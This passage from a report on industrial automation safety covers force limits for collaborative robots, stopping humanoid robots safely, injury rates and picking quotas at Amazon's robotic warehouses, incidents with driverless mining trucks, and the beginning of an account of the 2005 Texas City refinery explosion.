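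To use a force limit, the engineer has to convert it into a speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the usual model, which treats the body region as a spring. The energy of the collision must not compress the spring so far that the force exceeds the limit F. This gives a maximum speed of

v = F / √(kμ), where 1/μ = 1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ

Here k is the stiffness of the body region, and mᵣ and mₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. As an illustration, with a force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, a robot of 10 kilograms and a body region of 40 kilograms, the robot may move at up to 0.34 metres a second. If a heavy workpiece raises the robot's effective mass to 20 kilograms, the maximum falls to 0.26 metres a second. Both speeds are far below the 1 metre a second in the earlier example, but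 the robot needs no empty floor around it.

A workpiece with a sharp edge can also injure someone even when the robot stays within its force limit, because the edge concentrates the force on a small area. A force of 100 newtons, spread over a padded surface of 10 square centimetres, produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same force on a metal edge with a contact area of a tenth of a square centimetre produces 1,000. A force sensor in the arm would not detect the difference, so a force-limited robot holding a knife can still cut someone.

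Bricher and Müller measured force and pressure on their arm at five speeds, with ten repetitions. When the arm moved towards the worker, the force determined how fast it could go. When it moved downwards and could squeeze a hand, the pressure mattered as well. The resulting speed limits apply only to that task, because the contact depends on the tool and the arm's position, so the arm's manufacturer cannot set them at its own factory. Occupational Health & Safety's *Epson Expands Industrial Robot Safety Portfolio with First Collaborative Robot* (2026) notes that Epson's new force-limited arm may run without barriers only after a risk assessment that covers the tools, the surrounding equipment and the materials.

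### Robots that fall when they lose power

Distance monitoring works only if a stopped robot is safe. A fixed arm with brakes and a cart with a low, wide base largely meet this condition, but a two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this problem the "fail-passive gap". A conventional emergency stop can cut the power immediately (Stop Category 0), but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over and could hit the person who pressed the button.

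Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid to find out how much conventional safety engineering could achieve. The robot carried small cubes between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety controller sent the stop command over a wireless link. Engineers can assess these parts by established methods. In a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machinery, two heavy-duty switches cut the power as the last step, with a calculated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours of operation. In the humanoid's cell, the robot's own balancing software replaces those switches, and nobody has established how often that software fails.

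The stop is also slow. The light curtain, controller and wireless link normally take up to about 0.1 seconds, and the robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to reach a balanced standstill. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. This seems to leave out the longest wireless delay their settings allow, 192 milliseconds, which would bring the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 2 metres in 1.3 seconds, more than the shorter side of the cell.

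Stopping a walking robot faster does not always make it safer, because braking too hard can cause a fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. The engineers interrupted communication in twelve tests, and the robot came to a stable standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still pass all twelve tests more than a quarter of the time, and certification concerns failures that are many orders of magnitude rarer.

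*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), which three of the same Siemens engineers co-wrote, proposes a partial remedy. A neural network estimates whether the robot can still stop safely, so that the stop can begin before that becomes impossible. This may well prevent falls, but as Ding and colleagues point out, an estimate learned from data does not provide a certifiable failure rate.

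### A standard due in 2028

No published ISO standard covers the risks of industrial mobile robots that balance actively. According to the proposal for a new standard, available from the British trade body MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial settings. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. According to ISO, it will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and will exclude robots that a person steers continuously. Part 2 will cover integration.

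In June 2026, the text was a committee draft under review. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Franklin calls the three-year schedule fast for a standard, but companies are already selling the robots.

*The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint in mid-2026, meanwhile describes some manufacturers' own solutions. Neura Robotics says that its 80-kilogram humanoid will try to recover its balance after a fault and, if it cannot, will collapse onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate avoids the risk of toppling by putting arms on a heavy wheeled base. Agility's humanoids already work at a car-parts factory, but inside a Plexiglas cage.

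Makers of humanoid robots told the Journal that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by one. They have an interest in saying so, but nothing in the public record clearly contradicts them. The mishaps in the story happened outside factories. One humanoid danced out of control in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Few humanoids work close to people yet, and some of those in factories are behind a barrier, so the lack of serious injuries is weak evidence that they are safe.

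Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American startup valued at $39 billion, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI's robot could*). He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. According to Robotics & Automation News (2025), he claims in the complaint that the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to do this in impact tests. He also claims that a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door. Robotics & Automation News gives the depth of the gash as three-quarters of an inch, but Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* gives it as a quarter of an inch. Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.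 No court appears to have ruled on the claims.

If the test results are accurate, power and force limiting cannot be the robot's main safeguard unless a reliable function limits the force even when the software makes a mistake. The results do not show that the robot would ever strike anyone.

### Who sets the limits

The argument that such functions make a human overseer unnecessary is strong for an ordinary robot arm. Suppose a person with a stop button replaces the sensor in the earlier example and takes one second to notice the danger and press the button. The robot moving at 1 metre a second then needs a separation of 3.2 metres instead of 0.88. That distance is for an attentive person, and Bainbridge gave good reasons to think nobody stays attentive for a whole shift. A person might notice something the sensor misses, but the sensor is clearly better as the main protection.

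However, somebody has to supply every number in the calculation. The integrator measures the braking time with a particular load, and a heavier load or worn brakes will lengthen it. A worker who fits a new gripper may change the contact pressure without changing anything the robot can measure. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* therefore treats a risk assessment as specific to one installation. The American standard for industrial mobile robots gained a third part in 2026, which sets out the user's responsibilities, according to ANSI, the US standards body. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also adds cybersecurity requirements, presumably because an intruder who can raise a speed limit can remove the protection without touching the machine.

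This is still human oversight, of the kind Gaube and colleagues call systemic. The person doing it needs authority over the settings and time to test them, but not fast reactions. Its failures can also be harder to notice than failures in watching the robot, because a robot with an outdated speed limit works normally until it hits someone.

Learned software need not affect workers' safety much if it only plans the robot's path, because a separate, conventional controller can enforce the speed limit and separation distance on any path. Safety is harder to show when the protection itself depends on software whose failures nobody can quantify. Bricher and Müller's cameras rely on a neural network to detect people, and the humanoid relies on its balancing software to carry out a stop. Ding and colleagues gave their robot an obstacle stop based on its own laser sensor but left it out of the safety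 argument because they had not established how reliable it was.

Some developers want to bring the two kinds of software closer together. Nvidia's Amit Goel told the Journal that a humanoid's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to exchange information often. This could avoid needless stops, but the more information the two share, the harder it will be to show that one still works when the other fails. A software update could also change how long the robot takes to stop, which would invalidate the measured separation distance. Someone has to know about the update, decide whether to repeat the tests, and keep people away from the robot in the meantime.

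People also have to decide what a safe stop is. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams must define in advance which states an autonomous robot is allowed to end up in when it loses permission to continue. For a fixed arm this is usually simple. A humanoid carrying a heavy part past a worker could freeze, step back or put the part down, and the best choice depends on the load, the floor and where the worker is likely to be. The robot's manufacturer knows little about any of these, so someone at the workplace has to help make the choice before the robot starts work.

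## Robotic warehouses and injury rates

Limiting how close a robot gets to people and how much force it uses can stop it from hitting anyone, but a worker who has to keep up with it can still strain a shoulder. Warehouses are a good example. In a traditional fulfilment centre, where a retailer stores goods and packs orders, pickers walk along the shelves to collect items. In a robotic one, mobile robots bring tall containers of goods to a picker, who stays at one workstation. The robots take over most of the walking and much of the heavy lifting, so we might expect fewer injuries.

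### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, tested this by comparing injury records from 2016 to 2020 at 141 Amazon fulfilment centres, some with robots and some without. Centres with robots had a 40 per cent lower rate of severe injuries, meaning those that made the worker miss days of work, but a 77 per cent higher rate of non-severe injuries.

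According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often put the worker on light duty. The label can mislead, because a painful shoulder that puts someone on light duty for three months counts as non-severe, while a cut that keeps someone at home for two days counts as severe.

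Whether total injuries rise depends on the share that are severe without robots. Suppose a traditional centre has four severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers a year. With robots, it would have 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries, so the total would rise from 8 to 9.5. The total would fall only if severe injuries made up more than about two-thirds of injuries without robots.

The result could also reflect how injuries are classified. If robotic centres have more light-duty jobs to offer, an injured worker can stay at work instead of going home, and the same injury counts as non-severe. A second test by Ravindran and colleagues avoids most of this problem. It compared sprains and strains with injuries such as cuts, fractures and bruises during busy periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday. In these periods, sprains and strains rose more, relative to the other injuries, at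 robotic centres than at traditional ones. A faster pace of work would produce that pattern, but a difference in classification probably would not.

Amazon decided which centres got robots, so this is still not an experiment. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report on Amazon by the majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which is responsible for labour, associates robots with centres that store smaller items. Lighter goods could explain part of the drop in severe injuries.

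Simpler comparisons seem to contradict the study. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) summarises an investigation by the news organisation Reveal of internal records from more than 150 warehouses. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, which reported 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54 per cent more than at non-robotic sites.

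The contradiction probably comes from differing definitions. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury* (2024) reports 6.1 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon in 2023. That is nearly all of the 6.54 injuries per 100 that Amazon had to record that year, so the report's "serious" injuries almost certainly include those that led only to light duty.

Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both lost-time injuries and all recordable injuries than its other sites. The lost-time claim fits the study, but the claim about all recordable injuries is harder to reconcile with it, unless the robotic sites have improved since 2020 or the other sites include buildings where people do different work, such as delivery stations.

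### Why factories show a different pattern

The evidence on industrial robots is more favourable. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, used injury records that OSHA collected from about 80,000 American workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. They did not know how many robots each workplace had, so they estimated the exposure of each local labour market by adding up, over all industries,

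(the industry's share of local jobs in 1990) × (robots in that industry nationally per thousand workers)

An area with many car plants becomes more exposed to robots when carmakers buy them. Other changes in the American economy could affect both robot purchases and injuries, so the economists used robot adoption in nine European countries to isolate the part of the increase in American robot use that came from better technology.

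An increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure (1.34 robots per thousand workers) reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers a year, or 16 per cent. In manufacturing, the reduction was 1.75, or 28 per cent. The actual growth in robots over the period was much smaller than one standard deviation and corresponds to about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers. Areas that gained more robots after 2005 had not been getting safer faster in the late 1990s, which supports the view that robots caused the reduction.

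Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect of robots on injuries in transport or in retail and wholesale trade. Their estimate for transport is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Their robot counts exclude automated storage systems, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses.

The two studies differ in a more surprising way as well. The factory robots reduced injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer, but had no significant effect on those that led to time off alone. The improvement was therefore mostly in the milder cases, which are the ones that became more common in robotic warehouses. (Gihleb and colleagues warn that employers may not report days off accurately.)

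Both results make sense given the work each kind of robot leaves to people. A welding or packing robot in a factory takes over the repetitive movement, and the economists found that areas with more exposure to robots had a smaller share of workers in very physical occupations. A warehouse robot takes over the walking between movements, while a person still does the reaching, turning and grasping. The walking was tiring, but it presumably gave the arms and shoulders some rest.

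### How the robots speed up the work

In online posts that the warehouse researchers analysed, workers at robotic centres called the job "not physically exhausting" and better than work at an older site. But they reported much higher targets, in some cases two to three times as many picks per hour, according to George Mason University. If a robot halves the risk of strain for each item but the worker handles three times as many items an hour, the risk per hour still rises by half.

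Workers at robotic sites told the Senate HELP Committee's staff that Amazon expected up to 450 picks an hour, or one every eight seconds. On a machine that seals small packages, the target could be 600 an hour, or 5,400 repetitions in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. These are the highest figures workers gave, and others reported lower ones for similar jobs.

The containers have pockets from ankle height to above the worker's head. Amazon tells workers to fetch a step stool for the high ones and to lift close to the body, but both take time. At some stations, a timer on the screen counts the seconds since the last scan. One worker said it was almost impossible to think about posture with the timer running.

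Ravindran and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries "at least partially" to this faster pace, which the robots make possible but managers set as a target. If managers lowered the target, workers at the same workstation would keep much of the benefit of walking and lifting less, but the company would lose some of the productivity it bought the robots for.

### The dispute over Amazon's record

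Bernie Sanders, a prominent critic of Amazon, chaired the committee during its 18-month investigation. His staff interviewed 135 current and former workers, who had volunteered and so may have had worse experiences than most. The injury rates are less likely to be biased in this way because they come from Amazon's own reports to OSHA. The table shows recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers. Recordable injuries include those that lead to days off, restricted work or medical treatment beyond first aid.

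| Year | All Amazon warehouses | US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon emphasises that its injury rate has fallen since 2019, by 27 per cent according to these figures. The committee's staff accept that the rate fell, but point out that 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24 per cent higher than in 2017. The 2023 rate was only about 10 per cent lower than in 2017.

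Amazon also says that its rates are close to the average for large warehouses, those with 1,000 workers or more. The staff prefer the average for warehouses of all sizes, which was 4.8 in 2023, because only 40 per cent of Amazon's warehouses are that large. They add that Amazon employs nearly 80 per cent of the people who work in large warehouses, so the average for that group largely reflects Amazon's own rates.

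Amazon is right that warehouse size may affect injury rates, but size does not explain the gap between Amazon and other companies. According to The Nation (2024), Amazon accounts for 79 per cent of employment in large warehouses and 86 per cent of the injuries. This implies that its large warehouses have about 1.6 times the injury rate of other companies' large warehouses.

Amazon also argues that it records injuries more conscientiously than other companies. Supply Chain Dive reports that Amazon gave this explanation when Reveal found injury rates at 23 of its sites that were more than double the national average. Tech Brew adds that Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said that the time it allows for recuperation inflated the numbers. The Senate staff allege the opposite, that Amazon's on-site clinics keep some injuries off the record by delaying referrals to outside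 doctors. Either practice would distort comparisons with other companies, and the published rates cannot show which has the larger effect.

### What Amazon's analysts found

The most informative evidence in the report comes from Amazon's own documents. Injuries at its warehouses had fallen by 40 per cent early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the company stopped disciplining slow workers and allowed unlimited unpaid leave. In 2020, it set up a study called Project Soteria to find out why. The analysts tested 42 possible factors, using data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

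The analysts found that injury risk rose with the number of items a worker processed per hour. In some facilities, a worker's risk doubled after a first written warning for slowness. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15 per cent lower likelihood of a reported injury. They proposed that Amazon extend the pause in discipline and test more generous leave. Senior managers refused and asked for measures that would not reduce productivity or delay deliveries.

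In 2021, a second team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury increased. It also devised a way to keep workers below that number. Amazon tested how the limit would affect customers and decided not to introduce it.

Amazon says the Project Soteria analysis was wrong. Another internal team reviewed it and suggested that the injuries resulted from workers' "frailty" and "intrinsic likelihood of injury", and Amazon repeatedly told the committee that this second analysis was accurate. Frailty does not easily explain why injuries fell so sharply within weeks, though it may explain why one of two people working at the same speed gets hurt. However, the pandemic changed many other things at the same time, including who came to work.

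Project Soteria's findings have weaknesses. A worker already in pain may slow down, receive a warning and only then report the injury, in which case the warning did not cause it. More leave may also reduce reports of injuries rather than injuries themselves, because people can recover at home without telling anyone. This seems to be common. *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) describes a survey in which more than two-thirds of Amazon's US warehouse workers said they had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion. But these doubts were a reason to test the proposals at a few sites, as the analysts had asked to do with leave.

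### Who can slow the line

Amazon's conveyor belts have stop buttons, but one worker told the Senate HELP Committee's staff that managers would shout to ask who had pressed one and order people to restart the belt. Some belts stop automatically and show a blue light when overloaded. Another worker said managers then came over to tell everyone to speed up.

Sterz and colleagues would still count such a button as a real option, but it is designed for emergencies. Strain builds up over thousands of movements, and no single movement gives a worker an obvious reason to stop the belt.

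The worker's other option is to work more slowly, which the software records. One employee received a written warning in December 2023 for 34 minutes of unexplained idle time. He had told his manager he needed the toilet several times, and the manager excused 14 of the original 48 minutes.

This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person monitors a machine and corrects it. In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) describes a fear that collaborative robots will reduce workers' autonomy and allow more intrusive control. At Amazon, much of the control comes from scanners and screens, so it does not depend on robots.

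Floor managers have little power over the pace either. At several sites, software selects which of the slowest workers they should speak to, and one manager said her superiors confronted her if she did not. The Soteria and Elderwand analysts were carrying out what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. They knew a good deal about the risk but had no authority to change the targets, and the executives who had that authority turned them down.

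Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. It told the committee that it compares workers with others who do the same job at the same site, and that the slowest 5 per cent may face discipline but are rarely dismissed. However, one worker gave the committee's staff a photograph of a whiteboard with hourly targets, and the staff saw a similar whiteboard at a fulfilment centre in Maryland. A ranking can put more pressure on workers than a fixed target, because somebody is always in the slowest 5 per cent, however fast everyone works. In 2020, Amazon disciplined workers in this group only if they were also below half of the expected rate, which would have limited this effect, but the committee's staff could not establish whether that condition still applied.

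By December 2024, four states had passed laws that require warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and the penalties for missing them. California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over its quotas in June 2024. These disclosure laws give workers evidence to challenge a warning. They are harder to apply when employers rank workers against each other, because the speed a worker needs depends on how fast colleagues work that week and can't be known in advance. Amazon's injury rate fell slightly in 2022 and 2023, but the rate is national, so it is impossible to tell from it whether disclosure in a few states contributed.

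Disclosure also does not change the pace of work. The federal bill the Senate staff recommended would ban quotas that prevent workers from following safety rules or using the toilet, and would require OSHA to write an ergonomics standard. That standard could include a repetition limit like the one Project Elderwand calculated. The limit would work much like a speed limit on a collaborative robot. The system could stop sending containers once a picker reached it, so no worker would have to risk a warning by slowing down.

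## Driverless haul trucks in mines

An open-pit mine cannot separate people from machines as neatly as a robotic warehouse, where a picker stays at one workstation while the robots drive elsewhere. Driverless trucks that carry 300 tonnes of rock share the mine's roads with graders, water carts and light vehicles that have people inside, and the person who supervises the trucks may be in another city.

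Rio Tinto began trials of driverless haul trucks in Western Australia in 2008. More than 50 now work at its Greater Nammuldi iron ore mine, which a reporter toured for the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. The trucks follow predefined GPS courses, while controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, coordinate and monitor them. There is about one controller for every 25 trucks.

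GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in July 2026, including some that are ready for autonomy but may not yet use it. China has 3,843 of them, about two-thirds, and Australia has the second most. A year earlier, Australia had 1,024, up from 927 in 2024, according to Mining Technology. Rio Tinto runs more than 400 in the Pilbara, Western Australia's main iron ore region, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Fortescue extends autonomous mining truck agreement with Caterpillar*. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill mine. Although China has more trucks, the most detailed public evidence on their safety seems to come from Western Australia.

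### The layers between a person and a truck

At Greater Nammuldi and similar mines, several layers of protection keep trucks away from people:

1. The control system holds a map of the roads in the autonomous zone and assigns each truck a lane. A truck that leaves its lane brakes.
2. The map restrains only the trucks, so a gate keeps out people who have no reason to be in the zone.
3. Before a crewed vehicle goes through the gate, its driver logs on to the system, and a controller confirms by radio that the vehicle is visible in it. This should catch a vehicle whose transmitter is missing or faulty.
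4. Inside the zone, the vehicle transmits its position, and the system draws a virtual bubble around it. Trucks slow down or stop to stay clear of the bubble, even if the driver has taken a wrong turn. If the vehicle loses its connection, nearby trucks stop.
5. A screen in the vehicle shows each truck's "permission line", the stretch of road it is about to use. A driver who reads it correctly can give way before the truck has to brake.
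6. Lasers and radar on the truck detect obstacles that have no transmitter, such as a fallen rock. They are also the main protection when the system has a vehicle's position wrong.
7. Every vehicle has a red emergency button that can stop the system if everything else fails, provided that somebody notices the danger in time.

These layers are less independent than they look, because the lanes, the bubble and the permission lines all rely on the same control system and network. If the network fails, the trucks stop, but if it is working and transmits a wrong map, there is no warning. The layers also protect people in vehicles much better than people on foot, because someone who steps out leaves the bubble's transmitter and the emergency button behind, unless the mine also issues portable ones.

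### When the map and the road disagree

Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, analysed 53 summaries of incidents with driverless haul trucks that mines reported to the Western Australian regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. In the largest group, 18 incidents, a crewed vehicle entered a truck's permission line and the truck braked. Seven of the 18 ended in a collision. Mines are more likely to report a collision than a truck that stopped in time, so this proportion probably overstates how often braking fails to prevent a collision.

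One of the seven was the 2014 collision with a water cart at an intersection that existed only in the control system. It happened at BHP's Jimblebar mine, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY*. The water cart had a screen that could show the truck's path, but WorkSafe WA found that the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries. A sign at the intersection might have prevented the collision, because a driver normally looks at the road.

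Several other drivers had trouble with the screen, which shows what a truck will do next but requires them to look away from the road. One misread a truck's location on the map at night, while a light tower was shining into his windscreen, and stopped three metres from the truck. Another was zooming out to find a truck's permission line when its headlights turned towards him. A third was looking at a screen between the front seats, outside his normal field of view, and the two vehicles stopped about four metres apart.

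People on the ground sometimes correct mistakes in the map. In May 2018, a driverless drill crossed a line of cones into an area where a crewed drill was working, because somebody had entered the wrong boundary in the control system. Workers saw it and called the control room, and the operator stopped it about 15 metres from the crewed drill. The workers relied on the operator to stop the drill, and there was enough time because drills move slowly. A radio call would have been little use against a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour.

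### Wet roads and lost signals

Ten of the 53 incidents involved trucks that lost traction on wet roads. In July 2017, an empty truck was descending a curved ramp at 47 kilometres an hour when its rear wheels began to slip. It braked moderately and slowed to 9 kilometres an hour, but then left its programmed path, which triggered hard braking. The truck slid into a windrow, the bank of earth at the side of the road. The initial investigation suggested that somebody had put too much water on the ramp to keep down dust. Engineers found the truck had "operated as designed", but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues question the design because hard braking may not be the best response to a slide.

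Rain caused a more serious incident at Jimblebar in March 2019. An unloaded truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to the regulator's account in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. Fully Loaded reports that BHP had a procedure for restricting speeds but had not applied it to the driverless fleet, because the weather changed suddenly. While investigating, the regulator ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place.

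Drivers in the two cabs would probably have seen the rain or felt the wheels slip, and slowed down without asking anyone. A controller cannot see the road surface and has to rely on people in the pit to report it, but can slow many trucks at once. Whether this arrangement is safer in a storm depends on how quickly somebody reports the rain, unless the trucks can detect moisture themselves.

Losing the network should be less dangerous, since the trucks are designed to stop, but there is a risk when they start again. In February 2019, one of Fortescue's trucks lost its connection while reversing and stopped. When the signal returned, the truck's laser sensor detected a parked truck behind it. The truck stayed where it was at first, but then reversed into the parked one. The company's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think some kind of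 communication error must have occurred between the truck and the control room. Neither truck had anyone in it, but a light vehicle could have been parked in the same place.

### Recovering a stopped truck

When a driverless truck stops unexpectedly, there is no driver in the cab, so a worker may have to travel to it and climb aboard. Automation therefore removes thousands of hours in the cab but adds short periods in which a worker stands next to a truck without necessarily knowing what it will do. The two operators who tried to board trucks that then drove off were doing this job.

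Having a driver in the cab does not always prevent danger either. In October 2018, a driverless truck stopped on a ramp, and other driverless trucks passed it in a single lane. A worker sent to recover the truck started it and drove up the ramp into the path of another truck that was overtaking. The recovered truck did not begin to broadcast its position until some time after the restart, so the system did not stop the other truck. Nothing in the cab indicated this delay, and the driver could not see the truck behind him. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, every component worked as intended, so an analysis limited to component failures would have missed the danger.

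Maintenance workers on the railways that serve the mines face a similar risk. Shane Roulstone, a coordinator for the union alliance that represents Pilbara mineworkers, told the BBC about an autonomous train that ran into the back of a broken-down train in May 2024. Workers repairing the front of the broken-down train got out of the way before the impact.

After the boarding incident, the regulator told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck, and to make those states recognisable in the field. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) also asks mines to assess the risks before they allow anyone to override a safety control. Its most promising suggestion is that mines consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, or by having them follow another vehicle. Both methods could remove the need for anyone to board, so they rank higher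 in the hierarchy of controls than better indicator lights.

Because some trucks will still need hands-on repair, the NSW Resources Regulator (2025) lists the main steps of lockout among the critical controls for autonomous equipment.

### What the safety figures measure

Mining companies say driverless trucks have made their mines much safer. Rio Tinto (2018) reported no injuries attributed to its autonomous trucks since trials began ten years earlier. It has also reported about a tenth as many near-miss collisions at driverless sites as at crewed ones. Australian Mining reports that serious truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine have fallen by almost 90 per cent since it went driverless in 2017. An academic analysis cited by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that haul truck incidents of all kinds there fell by more than 90 per cent over four years, but it too used BHP's own records.

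Taking the driver out of the cab prevents some injuries by itself. In May 2018, a driverless truck slid on a wet ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side. Another truck was struck by lightning, which made a tyre explode and damaged the cab. Either incident could have killed a driver. Even if driverless trucks crashed as often as crewed ones, there would be no drivers in them to injure.

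This cannot explain the fall at Jimblebar, which was in incidents, not injuries. The trucks seem to avoid dangerous situations more often than human drivers did. But a mine that automates its trucks usually also redesigns its roads, controls access and puts transmitters on its other vehicles, and it could do much of this with drivers still in the trucks. The "before" period may also have included some automation, because BHP dates the change at Jimblebar to 2017, but the driverless truck that hit the water cart was working there in 2014.

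Differences in reporting probably bias comparisons with crewed trucks against the driverless ones. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres in front of a turning driverless truck, which braked to avoid it. The driver told nobody, and the mine found out only by replaying the system's data. A near miss between two crewed vehicles might never have been discovered. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. If so, better trucks may encourage people to take more risks around them, even though a truck on a wet road may not be able to stop.

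None of these sources gives the injury rate per hour spent in the pit near driverless trucks, which is the figure that matters most to the remaining workers. The regulator's summaries are more independent than the companies' figures, but they omit the hours the trucks worked. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Health and Safety Bulletin No. 9*, which reviewed the years 2019 to 2022, found that contact between heavy and light vehicles had killed and seriously injured workers in crewed mining. None of the driverless truck incidents that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe was fatal, and they conclude that driverless trucks have a markedly lower risk of collision. The evidence supports that conclusion, but not a precise figure such as 90 per cent.

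### The controller's workload

Haulage controllers have too much to do, whereas Bainbridge worried about operators with too little. In *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, Pascoe (2020) compared the causes of incidents with the experiences of mineworkers. One controller he interviewed called the work "relentless" and pointed out that 40 truck drivers at a crewed mine could think for themselves, whereas now one person planned the work for 25 trucks. If each of those trucks needed attention once an hour, the controller would have less than two and a half minutes for each, without counting calls from the pit.

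The controllers' work also comes in bursts. A network failure, a sliding truck and a breakdown can happen together, while field staff call by radio and telephone without knowing that the controller is already busy. Routine requests to enter the zone interrupt the controllers' "building" work, which needs sustained concentration. This work probably involves updating the virtual map. If so, the radio check that protects people entering the zone may also contribute to the kind of map error that endangers them once they are inside.

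Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also quote Chirgwin, a researcher who observed several control rooms. She often saw controllers go up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and sometimes a whole 12-hour shift, because nobody could relieve them. They also had to write reports by hand on events the system had already recorded. The shortage of controllers makes the job harder, so more of them burn out and leave. It also makes it difficult to release anyone for training.

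The main safety code, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), says that a driverless operation should be at least as safe as a crewed one, even when communications fail. It recommends that mines consider separate roads for light vehicles, design systems to fail to a safe state and formally manage changes to maps and software. The code is not binding, but courts can use it as evidence of what a mine should have known. According to the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, the safety provisions of the Act on which the code rests were replaced in March 2022. The code is still available from the regulator.

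The code also explicitly excludes remote operations centres. In 2015, many controllers still worked at the mine, but companies have increasingly moved them to cities. The code therefore covers the road, the gate and the truck, but sets no limit on how many trucks a controller in Perth may supervise or how long that person may work without relief.

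## Control rooms of process plants and power grids

Refineries and chemical plants have relied on control rooms for much longer than mines have. A board operator watches screens and adjusts valves from a distance, while outside operators check equipment and turn some valves by hand. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The most detailed public account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The people who died worked for contractors and were in or near trailers beside the unit that caused the explosion, and none of them was operating it.

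### How the tower overfilled

The crew was restarting part of the unit after a month of maintenance. The main component of that part was a 52-metre distillation tower, which heated hydrocarbons to separate the light ones from the heavy ones. In normal operation, liquid covered only the bottom of the tower. A level transmitter measured a 1.5-metre span within the lowest 2.7 metres, so it could not measure any higher liquid level.

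The night shift filled the tower until the transmitter read 99 per cent. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. A second, independent alarm should have sounded slightly later but did not, and nobody noticed. The operator who had filled the tower went home about an hour early and left a one-line note in the logbook without explaining which equipment was already full.

Shift directors left a morning meeting with the understanding that the unit would not start, because the storage tanks seemed to be full. Nobody told the crew, who resumed the startup at 9:51. Because of another misunderstanding, about which product should go to storage, the board operator thought he had to hold back the heavy liquid and kept the valve at the bottom of the tower shut. Liquid flowed into the tower for about three hours with almost none leaving.

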